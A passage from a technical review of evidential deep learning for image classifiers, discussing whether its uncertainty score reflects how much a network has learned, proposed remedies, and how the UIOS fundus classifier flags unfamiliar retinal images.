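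| 0 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.83 |
| 7 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 97 | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.001 |

Hasan and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes and any penalty weight, more evidence always lowers the loss, which approaches zero but never reaches it. Since no finite amount of evidence is best, the amount a network ends up with must depend on practical matters such as the number of epochs and the learning rate. Two networks with the same accuracy could therefore have very different typical values of *u*, and a threshold chosen for one may be useless for the other.

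Training a network to produce more evidence can also raise its evidence for unfamiliar images. *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* argues that the easiest way for a network to produce more evidence is to enlarge all its features and weights. Such a network amplifies any input, so even random noise yields large evidence.

### No term for unfamiliar images

Developers compute all three loss terms on training images only. Two networks could give identical outputs on every training photograph of nine eye conditions but differ on a photograph of a tenth disease, with one assigning it no evidence and the other assigning it 50 units of evidence for glaucoma. Their training losses would be equal, so training does not favor the first network, even though developers hope for low evidence on unseen diseases.

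Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, describe the KL penalty as a deliberate way to keep uncertainty high far from the training data. The CIFAR-10 results of Chen and colleagues partly fit this description, because the penalty cut evidence about sixteenfold on unfamiliar images but only about fourfold on familiar ones. However, the larger reduction on unfamiliar images is a side effect of how the network generalises from familiar images, so it can be strong for one kind of unfamiliar image and absent for another.

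### Training on unfamiliar images

The most direct fix is to include unfamiliar images in the training set. Malinin and Gales did this in 2018 with Prior Networks, which are trained to output a sharp Dirichlet distribution around the correct class for a familiar image and a flat one for an unfamiliar image. The loss is the KL divergence between the output and this target. Their later version reverses the direction of the divergence, so an unfamiliar image with evidence of 18, 1 and 1 incurs a loss of 2.48, and one with no evidence incurs none. The standard evidential loss does not penalize evidence on unfamiliar images.

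Prior Networks still need only one pass per image. Gao and colleagues note that Prior Networks output the parameters of a prior distribution, while evidential networks output those of a posterior. For detection, the training data matter more than this formal difference. Malinin and Gales reported that Prior Networks outperformed softmax and Monte Carlo dropout at detection on handwritten digits and everyday photographs. Training them requires a collection of unfamiliar images, and the result depends on how well that collection represents the images the network will later receive.

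A hospital could easily collect some kinds of out-of-distribution images for training. Public collections contain many everyday photographs, but these mostly teach a network to reject images that are obviously not medical. Routine imaging also produces failed photographs, and Wang and colleagues collected many for their fundus study. Photographs from another scanner are harder to use, because the network would learn to reject that scanner's images even though it may be able to classify them accurately.

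Unseen diseases are the hardest kind of unfamiliar image to handle. The clinics in that study also had photographs of diseases outside the nine classes, so an archive can contain suitable training examples. If a disease has plenty of photographs, though, the developers could make it a tenth class. Diseases with only a handful would serve better as unfamiliar examples, and a hospital most needs the uncertainty score for diseases with none. Training on a few rare diseases may lower the evidence for others that look similar, but this isn't guaranteed for a disease that looks like a healthy eye. The hospital would also have to keep some unfamiliar diseases out of training to test the result fairly.

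Generated images could replace real out-of-distribution examples in training. Chen and colleagues describe one method that uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and rebuilds them, to make artificial images close to the familiar ones. Another method adds distant images to the close ones. However, a generator trained on nine diseases has no information about the lesions of a tenth. Pandey and colleagues conclude that out-of-distribution images may not be available in practice, and design their method to work without them.

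### Tying evidence to the training data

Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann proposed Posterior Networks in 2020 to assign low evidence to unfamiliar images without needing such images in training. The network reduces an image to a short list of features. For each class, a separate model estimates the density of that class's training images in that feature space. The evidence for a class is the density at the new image's position multiplied by the number of training images in the class.

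A probability density must integrate to one, so raising it in one place lowers it elsewhere. An image whose features lie far from those of all the training images therefore gets almost no evidence, regardless of the training loss. Evidence in these networks also behaves much more like a count of cases than it does in a standard evidential network. At the same density, a diagnosis with 1,000 training photographs gets twice the evidence of one with 500, so a rare disease may look uncertain even if it was in the training data.

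Posterior Networks require training an additional density model, which works on features rather than images. If the earlier layers give a new lesion the same features as a known one, the new lesion still receives high evidence. In tests by Chen and colleagues, they barely differed from standard evidential networks on everyday photographs, with an average AUPR of 82.5% against 82.3%, and were slightly less accurate. When trained on handwritten digits, they were worse at detecting Japanese characters, with 94.6% against 96.3%. In *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning*, a successor, Natural Posterior Networks, detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.86, against 0.80 for the standard method. The two papers used different networks and training schedules, so the advantage may depend on the set-up.

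### Images from which the network stops learning

A training image can also have too little evidence. Pandey and Yu prove that if a network outputs zero evidence for every class on a training image, it learns nothing from that image, even though the image is labelled. With ReLU, this happens whenever all the raw scores are negative. With softplus, the gradient shrinks gradually as the scores fall. If a three-class softplus network gives every class a raw score of −5, the gradient for the correct class is about 200 times smaller than in a softmax network with equal scores.

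The effect appeared in an experiment with four handwritten digits. A softmax network soon learned all four, but a ReLU evidential network learned only two, reduced its evidence for the other two to zero, and made no further progress on them. The KL penalty cannot help, because it pushes evidence down and never raises it for the correct class. When a softplus network was trained on CIFAR-100 with the penalty at full strength, 59% of the 50,000 training images ended up with average evidence of at most 0.01 per class.

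A network could fail to learn from rare or unusual cases in a hospital's training set. It would then report high uncertainty about diseases it had been trained on, and clinicians would receive cases that a better-trained network could have handled.

The remedy of Pandey and Yu, a model called RED, uses the exponential function to produce evidence and adds a term to the loss:

$$L_{\text{cor}} = -u \ln e_{\text{correct}}$$

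Training treats *u* as a constant in this term. The push to increase the correct class's evidence then has strength *u*, which is highest when the network has no evidence and falls as evidence accumulates. RED mainly improves accuracy. With the squared-error loss, it raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 43.0% for the plain exponential network to 75.7%. With the logarithmic loss, which is less affected by the problem, accuracy rose only from 76.1% to 76.4%. Detection of unfamiliar images hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.883 against 0.880 when those images were house numbers.

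The exponential function grows too quickly at high scores, turning a raw score of 10 into evidence of about 22,000. Pandey and colleagues replace it with a function that is exponential for negative scores and adds 1 to positive ones, so a score of 10 gives 11. They also switch off the extra term once the correct class has a positive raw score. This generalised version keeps the stronger signal at low evidence but grows more slowly at high evidence. They report improvements on everyday image classification, learning from a few examples and restoring damaged photographs of faces, but did not test it on medical images.

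### Reweighting and simplifying the loss

Fisher-information EDL, which Deng and colleagues introduced in 2023, keeps the Dirichlet output but reweights the parts of the loss. Fisher information measures how much an observation reveals about a parameter. For a Dirichlet distribution, it falls as evidence grows, so the method can give more weight to classes with little evidence. It needs no out-of-distribution images or extra passes through the network.

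The benefit of the method tested by Chen and colleagues varies with the amount of training data. On CIFAR-10, its average AUPR was 82.0%, no better than the 82.3% of standard evidential learning. But when the networks had to learn five classes from one image per class, its AUPR was 74.8%, compared with 65.4% for standard evidential learning. This could matter for rare diseases, although the test images showed everyday objects and birds.

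Chen and colleagues' method, Re-EDL, takes the opposite approach and removes parts of the loss. It drops the KL penalty and the variance term, leaving only the squared error of the mean probabilities. The variance term encourages overconfidence because it reaches zero only with infinite evidence. Re-EDL also makes the prior weight adjustable by replacing $\alpha_k = e_k + 1$ with $\alpha_k = e_k + \lambda$. With 100 classes, evidence of 100 for one class and none for the others, the standard rule gives that class a probability of only about 0.5, whereas a λ of 0.1 gives 0.91.

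Re-EDL had an average AUPR of 85.5% on the six unfamiliar collections, about three points above the standard method. Most of the gain came from images that look very different from the training images. AUPR rose from 82.3% to 89.9% on house numbers, but only from 87.1% to 88.3% on CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images. Images of an unseen disease are closer to the CIFAR-100 case because they also resemble the training images.

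The simpler loss has two drawbacks. Developers must tune λ for each task, and Chen and colleagues chose 0.8 for everyday photographs and 0.1 for digits. Removing the penalty also makes the network worse at detecting noisy images. When Chen and colleagues added moderate noise to the test photographs, the version that kept the penalty detected the noisy images with an AUPR of 83.0%, compared with 80.2% for Re-EDL.

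Re-EDL does not limit evidence either, because the squared error alone keeps falling as evidence for the correct class grows. Its networks gave familiar images about 830 units of evidence for the correct class and unfamiliar images about 300 units across all classes. A total of 300 corresponds to a *u* of roughly 0.03, so a clinic would need a threshold far below the values the formula seems to suggest.

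### Penalising all evidence and capping it

*Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* addresses the missing limit on evidence with a method called VI-EDL. It treats the class probabilities as a hidden quantity that the network must infer from the image, starting from a flat prior. Its loss keeps the squared error and the variance, but the KL penalty, weighted by β, has no mask and so applies to the evidence for all classes.

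In the three-class example with evidence for the correct class only, a β of 0.1 makes the loss lowest at about 6.5 units of evidence. Beyond that point the penalty grows faster than the error shrinks, and at 97 units the loss is more than twice its minimum. Training therefore limits the evidence, and even an easy image gets a confidence of only about 0.79. With a β of 0.5, the loss is lowest at 1.3 units and the confidence falls to 0.54. Developers have to choose β on validation images, and a value that is too high lowers the network's confidence on every image.

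The second change is to the final layer. The network learns a typical direction in feature space for each class, called a prototype, and computes evidence from the angle between the image's features and the prototype:

$$e_k = \text{softplus}\big(\gamma(\cos\theta_k - m)\big)$$

The cosine cannot exceed 1, so evidence cannot exceed softplus(γ(1 − *m*)). If γ is 20 and *m* is 0.5, the ceiling is about 10 units. Evidence depends only on the direction of the features, so unusually large features do not increase it. The network learns γ and *m* during training and can therefore raise the ceiling, but the KL penalty discourages this.

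On CIFAR-10, the AUROC for detecting house numbers was 0.33 without the cosine layer or the penalty, 0.82 with the cosine layer alone, 0.83 with the penalty alone and 0.94 with both. Accuracy also rose from 66.9% to 92.3%. Part of the gain may come from weak baselines, since the paper's softmax network reached only 82.9% accuracy, while Pandey and Yu got 95% from a softplus evidential network with the same architecture. The method also had the highest AUROCs among the evidential methods on blood-cell images.

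VI-EDL trains without unfamiliar images, and its ability to detect them depends on their features pointing away from every prototype. This is plausible for images of house numbers but less so for objects that resemble a known class. On CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble the training images, VI-EDL's AUROC was 0.876, compared with 0.874 for Re-EDL.

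## Whether low evidence means that the model does not know

A high *u* means that an evidential network has assigned a photograph little evidence. It is tempting to read more into the score, as a sign that the network has learned little about photographs of that kind. The reasoning runs as follows:

1. Epistemic uncertainty, which comes from gaps in what a model has learned, shrinks as the training data grow.
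2. The score *u* measures epistemic uncertainty.
3. Therefore *u* tells a clinician how much the network has learned about cases like this one.

The premise about growing data holds only if the new data come from the right kind of case, as Young's proof shows. The premise that *u* measures epistemic uncertainty is more doubtful. If it were true, training the same network on ten times as many glaucoma photographs should lower its *u* on new photographs. Researchers examined this in three papers published between 2022 and 2024 and concluded that the usual training losses do not produce this effect.

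### What a network can learn from labels

Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022), in *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification Through Loss Minimisation*, argue that labels cannot teach a network how uncertain to be. Labels are random draws from the true class probabilities, so a network with enough labels can estimate those probabilities. To estimate a Dirichlet distribution in the same way, it would need draws from that distribution, meaning many different sets of true probabilities for the same photograph, but a photograph has only one true set. The Dirichlet distribution describes a belief about that set, and there is no correct belief for a loss to compare it with.

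They illustrate the consequences with a coin that lands heads in 7 of 10 tosses. A learner must output a distribution over the coin's probability of heads. The squared-error part of the evidential loss averages the error over all the probabilities in that distribution, so it is lowest when the whole distribution sits on 0.7. The same happens after 700,000 heads in a million tosses, so the learner's distribution shows complete certainty whatever the sample size.

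A penalty for moving away from the flat distribution prevents this collapse, but the width of the distribution then depends on the penalty's weight λ and on the coin. A flat distribution has an average squared error of 1/3 for any coin. Predicting the exact probability gives an error of 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.05 for one that lands heads 95% of the time. Narrowing the distribution therefore reduces the error only slightly for the fair coin, and a modest penalty keeps it wide even when the learner has seen enough tosses to establish that the coin is fair.

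Bengs and colleagues set two conditions for a loss that represents epistemic uncertainty properly. The expected uncertainty should fall as observations accumulate, and with unlimited data the distribution should shrink to the true value. They prove that the loss without a penalty violates the first condition. They also offer proofs that, when a penalty is added, a large penalty weight λ violates the second condition and a very small one violates the first. They note that a λ that shrinks as the data grow could avoid the problem, but developers would then be setting the uncertainty themselves.

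Their simulation is less convincing than the argument. They computed the best distribution for 10 to 100,000 tosses and measured its entropy, which ranges from 0 for a single value to 9.97 for a flat distribution. For a fair coin and a λ of 0.1, the entropy fell from 7.4 to 1.6 as the tosses increased, which is roughly how epistemic uncertainty should behave. But the entropy was 6.53 both for 100 tosses with a λ of 0.1 and for 10,000 tosses with a λ of 10. This dependence on the ratio of tosses to λ suggests that the simulation counted the penalty once for the whole data set. An evidential loss adds the penalty for every image, so more images do not dilute it.

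### Retraining on fresh samples

Since there is no correct belief to compare a model's uncertainty with, researchers need another reference. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose repeating the whole training process on fresh data. For example, a hospital could train an ordinary classifier on 1,000 photographs, and do this a hundred times with new patients each time. For one patient's eye, the hundred classifiers might put the probability of glaucoma anywhere from 0.75 to 0.90. Jürgens and colleagues call the distribution of these answers the reference distribution. It shows how much a prediction depends on which patients were in the training set, and it normally narrows as the training sets get larger.

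They do not call the reference distribution the true epistemic uncertainty, since it also depends on the network's design and the training method. They argue that an evidential network with the same design should come close to it, but prove that this can fail. Their proof treats the penalty as an "uncertainty budget", in which λ fixes the total uncertainty that the network can spread over its training images. This total does not depend on the width of the reference distribution. The theorem shows only that for any source of data there is some λ at which the network's distribution differs from the reference, which leaves open whether a well-chosen λ could make them agree.

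They tested this on a small simulated problem with one input and two classes, retraining an ordinary network 100 times to obtain the reference distribution. They tried six values of λ from 0 to 0.5, and none brought the evidential network's distribution close to the reference. The two differed both where there were training data and where there were none. Without a penalty, the evidential network's Dirichlet parameters were still growing after 15,000 epochs. The problem was far simpler than diagnosis, but simulation can provide unlimited new training sets, which hospitals cannot collect.

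### A fixed target for the evidence

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out exactly where such losses lead. Their result is easiest to see for the logarithmic loss with a penalty on the evidence for all classes:

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{p \sim \mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)}[-\ln p_y] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

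Here *y* is the label. Let η be the true label distribution for an image, so that $\eta_k$ is the probability that an image like this one has label *k*. Averaging over the labels turns the first term into $-\sum_k \eta_k\,\mathbb{E}[\ln p_k]$. The flat distribution has the same density everywhere, so the KL term is the average of $\ln \mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha)$ plus a constant. Dividing by λ and writing ν for 1/λ gives

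$$\frac{L}{\lambda} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\ln \mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) - \sum_k \nu\eta_k \ln p_k\Big] + \text{const} = \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1+\nu\eta)\big] + \text{const}$$

The last step works because $\sum_k \nu\eta_k \ln p_k$ is, up to a constant, the logarithm of the density of a Dirichlet distribution with parameters $1 + \nu\eta_k$. The loss is therefore lowest when

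$$\alpha = \alpha_0 + \nu\,\eta(x)$$

where $\alpha_0$ holds the starting parameters, which here are all 1. The number of training images does not appear in this formula.

With three classes, a ν of 100 and a label distribution of 0.9 for glaucoma and 0.05 for each of the others, the target parameters are 91, 6 and 6, so *S* is 103 and *u* is 3/103, or about 0.03. The target is the same whether the model is trained on a thousand images or a million. *S* is also 103 for an image that is certainly glaucoma (101, 1 and 1) and for one split evenly between two diseases (51, 51 and 1). If training reached this optimum, every familiar image would have a *u* of about 0.03, whether its disease had 50 training photographs or 50,000.

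Changing ν to 10 makes the parameters 10, 1.5 and 1.5 and raises *u* to 0.23, although the data are the same. It also changes the usual measure of aleatoric uncertainty, the average entropy of the probabilities drawn from the Dirichlet distribution. The true label distribution has an entropy of 0.39 nats, but this average is 0.43 with a ν of 100 and 0.63 with a ν of 10, although aleatoric uncertainty should be a fixed property of the case.

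Shen and colleagues show that the same analysis applies to Posterior Networks and to Prior Networks trained with the later, reversed divergence. Posterior Networks are a surprising case because their evidence formula multiplies a density by the number of training images. However, the loss still favours the same total evidence, and the network can offset a larger count by spreading its features out, which lowers the density.

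The theorem assumes unlimited data and a network flexible enough to reach the minimum. Carlotti, Gligić and Farahi (2026) prove a counterpart for a finite training set in *Density-Informed Pseudo-Counts for Calibrated Evidential Deep Learning*. If the network fits every training label perfectly, each training image gets ν units of evidence for its labelled class and none for the others, so *u* is *K*/(*K* + ν) for every training image. With three classes and ν = 100, *u* is again 0.03.

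Shen and colleagues also found an error in the proofs of Bengs and colleagues about λ. The proofs take the entropy of a distribution concentrated on one point to be zero, but for a continuous distribution it is minus infinity. Any positive λ therefore gives such a distribution an infinite penalty, so the claim that complete certainty is the best answer for very small λ fails as stated. The claim about large λ becomes stronger, because the fixed target keeps the distribution at a finite width for every positive λ, however much data there is. The correction matters little in practice for small λ, since a λ of 0.0001 still gives a target strength of more than 10,000.

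### What carries over to the 2018 loss

Bengs et al., Jürgens et al. and Shen et al. all write the 2018 evidential loss of Sensoy et al. with a penalty on the whole Dirichlet distribution. The original loss does not penalise evidence for the correct class, so the formula for the fixed target does not apply to it directly.

Hasan and colleagues proved that the masked loss has no finite optimum when every image of a given kind has the same label. A finite optimum exists if the labels sometimes disagree. If a few photographs that look like glaucoma are labelled diabetic retinopathy, the penalty for those photographs applies to the glaucoma evidence and grows with it. The table gives the optimum for a three-class network with the penalty at full strength and the dissenting labels split evenly between the other two classes.

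| Share of labels that disagree | Evidence at the lowest loss | *u* |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | Falls towards 0 |
| 1% | 26 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 5 | 0.38 |

The number of images again has no effect on *u*. Under the masked loss, a higher *u* on a familiar kind of image would reflect disagreement among the labels, which is closer to aleatoric uncertainty than to uncertainty from a lack of training cases. This assumes that the network learns what similar images have in common. If it memorises each label separately, every image behaves like one with no label disagreement, and the evidence for it keeps growing.

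Training for more epochs on the same photographs would also lower *u* on the cleanly labelled ones. Adding photographs could lower it too, but as a side effect of longer training, because each epoch would then contain more updates to the network. The critics' conclusion therefore still holds for the 2018 loss, though for a different reason.

Preventing evidence from growing without limit makes the theorem apply again. The penalty in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* covers all classes. With a weight of 0.1 and three classes, the loss for a cleanly labelled image is lowest at about 8 units of total evidence, or 6.5 if the wrong classes have none. These figures are also the same for a thousand images as for a million.

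### Tests on everyday photographs

Shen and colleagues checked these predictions on CIFAR photographs with evidential methods that penalise all classes. They trained each method on datasets of different sizes and measured the average mutual information on held-out test images. Accuracy rose as the training sets grew, but mutual information stayed almost constant. When evidence is plentiful, mutual information and *u* both depend mainly on the strength, so *u* should also have stayed almost constant.

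They also varied λ from 0.0001 to 0.1 and tested how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detected four collections of unfamiliar images. A smaller λ always gave a higher average AUROC. With ten classes and a λ of 0.0001, the target strength is 10,010, which gives a *u* of 0.001 on familiar images. The best λ for detecting unfamiliar images thus produces scores far too small for a clinician to interpret as degrees of ignorance.

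The choice of λ may also explain why published results for the same method disagree. In tests of how well networks trained on CIFAR-10 detect photographs of house numbers, Shen and colleagues set λ to 0.0001 and measured an AUROC of 0.96 for the 2018 method. The same method reached 0.80 in *Variational Inference for Evidential Deep Learning* and 0.75 in the tests of Carlotti and colleagues, whose results varied widely between runs. The networks and training schedules also differed, so λ is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

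### The score as an energy detector

If *u* does not measure epistemic uncertainty, its success at detecting unfamiliar images needs another explanation. Shen and colleagues point to energy-based detection, a method from 2020 that does not use Dirichlet distributions. It computes an energy from a classifier's raw scores:

$$E(x) = -\ln \sum_k \exp(z_k)$$

Energy-based training lowers the energy of familiar images below one threshold and raises the energy of unfamiliar images above another. The matching quantity in an evidential network is −ln *S*, where *S* is the strength. A three-class image with a strength of 103 has an energy of −4.6, and one with no evidence has an energy of −1.1. Since *u* is *K*/*S*, *u* and this energy rank images in the same order. Training makes the energy low for familiar images, but a high energy does not inherently mean that the model lacks knowledge.

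An experiment by Shen and colleagues supports this reading. They replaced the evidential loss with a plain squared error that pulls the logarithms of the Dirichlet parameters towards a fixed target, with a large value for the labelled class and 1 for the others. The networks detected unfamiliar CIFAR images about as well as before, so the large targets for familiar images seem to matter more for detection than the probability theory behind the original loss.

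The match with energy-based detection is complete only for methods that train on unfamiliar images, such as Prior Networks. The standard evidential loss has no term for such images, and detection can vary widely without one. Belief Matching, which uses the logarithmic loss above and also lacks this term, could not tell familiar regions from unfamiliar ones on simulated two-dimensional points. When trained on CIFAR-10, however, it detected images of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.975.

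Methods that add a safeguard were not reliably better. Prior Networks changed noticeably when Shen and colleagues removed batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's internal values. In a Posterior Network with two features, the density model gave high uncertainty to empty regions, as intended, but the network mapped unfamiliar images to the same region as familiar ones.

Jürgens and colleagues agree that the score can be useful for detection, because detection needs only a ranking. If one photograph has a *u* of 0.04 and another 0.02, the first may well be more likely to be unfamiliar, even though neither number measures how much the network has learned. They suggest that the scores might estimate how densely the training data fill the feature space, but they say this hypothesis needs more research.

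### Redefining what the score measures

Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, accept that *u* does not vanish with unlimited data. They separate three sources of uncertainty: randomness in the label, the spread of the class probabilities for a given image, and doubt about the network's weights, which is the only one they call epistemic. A standard evidential network has only one set of weights, so it cannot express doubt about them. Liu and colleagues therefore defend *u* as a measure of the spread of the class probabilities, which they call distributional uncertainty.

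They support this by showing that, when evidence is plentiful, mutual information is approximately

$$I \approx \frac{K-1}{2S}$$

For the clear photograph with evidence of 18, 1 and 1, the formula gives 2/46, or 0.04, which matches the exact value to two decimals. So *u* is a good summary of how spread out the network's Dirichlet distribution is. The critics raised a different question, whether that distribution has the right width.

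Their account also makes the fixed target easier to understand. Evidential training treats each label as if it were ν cases, whereas a statistician would count each observed case once. With a ν of 100, a single label for a photograph has the weight of 100 identical cases. Training also starts again from the flat distribution for every image, so the labels of similar photographs add nothing to that total.

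Other papers defend the method more modestly. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) uses evidential learning to estimate how relevant search results are from users' clicks. It accepts that the loss does not produce a distribution of the right shape, and treats the output as a useful heuristic. A penalty spreads the distribution out, and training stops early, before the distribution can collapse to a point. On this view, a developer can justify *u* by testing how well it works on a particular task, but its values also depend on when training stops. *Position* (2025), which argues that current methods of estimating epistemic uncertainty are fundamentally incomplete, likewise finds that evidential scores are meaningful only relative to one another.

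### Making the evidence grow with the data

Carlotti and colleagues try to make the second premise true by changing how the network produces evidence. They train an ordinary classifier, fit a separate model of how densely the training images fill the feature space, and set

$$e_k = n \times \text{density}(x) \times p_k(x)$$

where *n* is the number of training images and $p_k(x)$ is the classifier's probability for class *k*. If the density at a photograph is 0.002 and there are 10,000 training images, the total evidence is 20, and a three-class network has a *u* of 0.13. With 100,000 images and the same density, the evidence is 200 and *u* falls to 0.015. The evidence also falls towards zero in regions with few training images. The scale is still partly arbitrary, because a density depends on the units in which the features are measured.

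With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the method, which needs only one pass per image, detected house numbers with an AUROC of 0.966, against 0.963 for a deep ensemble. For CIFAR-100 photographs, which are more similar to CIFAR-10, it reached 0.900, against 0.907. On the light spectra of galaxies and quasars, with stars as the unfamiliar class, it reached only 0.68, against 0.74 for the ensemble. Carlotti and colleagues attribute this weaker result partly to the limited number of training examples, which makes densities hard to estimate. Hospitals with small image collections could have the same difficulty.

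They also removed parts of the formula one at a time. Without the density, the AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 0.50, which is chance. Removing *n* did not change the AUROC, because *n* multiplies the evidence for every image by the same amount. It did make the class probabilities on familiar images less accurate, raising their squared error from 0.10 to 0.77, because there was too little evidence to move them far from an even split. A good AUROC therefore cannot show that *u* reflects the amount of training data, since *n*, the part of the formula that makes it do so, does not affect the ranking.

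### Distilling many networks into one

Shen and colleagues trace the whole problem to the use of a single set of weights. They train many networks and teach one evidential network to reproduce how much those networks disagree, a method called distillation. For example, if 100 networks each give a set of probabilities for a photograph, the evidential network learns the Dirichlet distribution that best fits those 100 sets. If the sets agree closely, the distribution is narrow and its strength is high.

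The strength then has a meaning outside the network. For parameters of 19, 2 and 2, the standard deviation of 0.08 describes how much the trained networks differ in the probability they give glaucoma. In the simplest statistical case, ten times as much data cuts the variance of an estimate to a tenth. The strength would then rise from 23 to about 239, and *u* would fall from 0.13 to about 0.013, as epistemic uncertainty should.

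In ensemble distillation, the networks form an ordinary deep ensemble. Another version takes less compute by using Monte Carlo dropout on a single network to produce the different predictions. Shen and colleagues proposed bootstrap distillation, in which each of 100 networks trains on a different random 80% of the training set. Its uncertainty fell steadily with more data, unlike that of the other evidential methods they tested, but they have not proved that it would fall to zero with unlimited data.

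Distillation also improved detection, mainly on the harder task, CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. For networks trained on CIFAR-10, the average AUROC over four unfamiliar collections was 0.95 for bootstrap distillation, 0.94 for Belief Matching and 0.93 for the 2018 method. For networks trained on CIFAR-100, the average was 0.76 for ensemble distillation, 0.71 for Belief Matching and 0.67 for the 2018 method. The dropout version needs less computation but did worse than ensemble distillation on both datasets.

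What *u* can mean depends on the source of the disagreement. *Position* distinguishes uncertainty caused by the training procedure, such as the random starting point, from uncertainty caused by limited data, and argues that many methods capture only the procedural kind. A model distilled from an ordinary ensemble would have the same limitation. Bootstrap distillation does vary the data, but its random 80% subsets overlap heavily. For a simple average, the variance between such subsets is only a quarter of the variance between fresh samples the size of the full training set, so the method may still understate how much the prediction depends on which patients are in the training set.

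This requires more computation during training, but the finished network still needs only one pass per image. Shen and colleagues trained 100 networks before distilling them, and found that larger sets, among those of 5 to 100 networks, gave better detection, especially on CIFAR-100. A hospital that adds a new diagnosis or images from a new scanner would have to repeat the whole process for *u* to reflect the new data.

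## How evidential classifiers respond to unfamiliar medical images

Even if the uncertainty score *u* does not measure how much a network has learned, it may still be higher for unfamiliar images than for familiar ones, and on everyday photographs it often is. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested their nine-class fundus classifier, UIOS (uncertainty-inspired open set), on all four kinds of unfamiliar image, from pictures of the wrong type to diseases missing from the training set.

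### Choosing a threshold from the classifier's mistakes

UIOS is a ResNet-50, a widely used image network, followed by a softplus layer that produces evidence for the nine conditions. Wang and colleagues trained it with the logarithmic form of the evidential loss and the masked penalty on wrong evidence. They also added their own term, the negative logarithm of the belief in the correct class. This term is infinite when the correct class has no evidence and reaches zero only when the belief is one. It therefore pushes up the evidence for the correct class on every training photograph, including those from which an ordinary evidential network might stop learning.

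They set the threshold on 2,008 validation photographs, all of the nine trained conditions. For every candidate threshold, they computed the share of wrong predictions it would flag (the true positive rate, TPR) and the share of right predictions it would flag (the false positive rate, FPR). They kept the threshold with the highest value of

$$2 \times \text{TPR} - \text{FPR}$$

Suppose one threshold flags 90% of the wrong predictions (the true positive rate, TPR) and 10% of the right ones (the false positive rate, FPR), while a lower threshold flags 95% and 18%. The formula, 2 × TPR − FPR, gives 1.70 for the first and 1.72 for the second, so it selects the second. Youden's index, the standard rule that Wang and colleagues adapted, is TPR − FPR. It gives 0.80 and 0.77, so it would select the first. Doubling the weight on the TPR catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

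The procedure gave a threshold of 0.1158. With nine classes, this corresponds to a strength of about 78, so UIOS flags every photograph with less than about 69 units of evidence. UIOS never flags a photograph that it classifies with more than 90% confidence, because *u* is always below the threshold at that confidence. No unfamiliar images influenced the threshold, so the later tests measured whether a threshold tuned on errors also catches unfamiliar images.

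### Wrong image types, bad photographs and untrained diseases

| Test images | Number | Share flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Trained conditions, same clinics | 2,010 | 9.75% |
| Trained conditions, public collection | 435 | 23.22% |
| Trained conditions, early or ambiguous signs | 3,716 | 47.55% |
| Untrained diseases, public collection | 502 | 82.27% |
| Untrained diseases, same clinics | 1,380 | 86.67% |
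| Unusable fundus photographs | 1,066 | 89.40% |
| Everyday photographs | 17,125 | 96.18% |
| Scans of retinal blood vessels | 304 | 99.01% |
| Cross-sectional retinal scans | 6,936 | 99.81% |

UIOS caught nearly all the images of the wrong type. It did slightly worse on everyday photographs than on retinal scans, although the photographs look less like the training images to a person. It missed 3.8% of the photographs, or about 650, and each of these would have received an eye diagnosis.

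The classifier missed more of the unusable photographs, about one in nine. It did even worse on diseases it was not trained on, where 184 photographs from the clinics and 89 from the public collection stayed below the threshold. All 273 patients would have received one of the nine trained labels without a warning.

The public collection may understate how hard it is to recognise unfamiliar photographs. It comes from a single Chinese eye hospital, the Joint Shantou International Eye Center, where some of the authors work. Wang and colleagues also removed categories such as cotton-wool spots, preretinal haemorrhage and laser spots, to avoid confusion between several abnormalities. These signs are common in diabetic retinopathy, one of the diseases the classifier was trained on, so the removed photographs would probably have been among the hardest to recognise as unfamiliar.

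UIOS flagged a larger share of the unfamiliar images than the other uncertainty methods on most of the sets. However, the entropy of an ordinary softmax model flagged slightly more of the images in the public collection that showed diseases absent from training, and an ensemble flagged slightly more of the blood-vessel scans. Each method had its own threshold, so part of any difference may reflect how strict the threshold was. The ensemble was made from checkpoints of a single training run, which usually differ less than separately trained networks do.

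### Early and ambiguous cases of trained diseases

Only the set of 3,716 photographs tests UIOS on early or ambiguous cases of the nine conditions it was trained on. Wang and colleagues had kept these cases out of the training set, and UIOS flagged almost half of them.

On this set, the average F1 score was 64.74% for the standard softmax model and 77.15% for UIOS. UIOS's score rose to 91.91% when Wang and colleagues left out the flagged photographs. That score covers only about 1,950 photographs, and the other 1,770 would have gone to an ophthalmologist. The paper's abstract compares 91.91% with 64.74%, but the higher score comes from an easier subset. On the same photographs, the gain over the softmax model was from 64.74% to 77.15%.

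Flagging helped with some diseases much more than others. With flagging, eight of the nine conditions had F1 scores between 89% and 97%, but age-related macular degeneration, which damages the centre of the retina, reached only 76.63%, up from 50.17% without flagging. If the errors for this disease divide evenly between missed cases and false alarms, UIOS still missed about one in four of the cases it did not flag. On the ordinary test photographs, the classifier had an F1 of 97.24% for the same disease even without flagging, so it had learned the disease's typical form well.

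A plausible reason is that early macular degeneration can look much like a healthy eye. UIOS may then output high evidence for "normal", which lowers *u* as much as evidence for the right diagnosis would. An unfamiliar feature raises *u* only if it leads the network to output less evidence, and a faint sign may not change the output.

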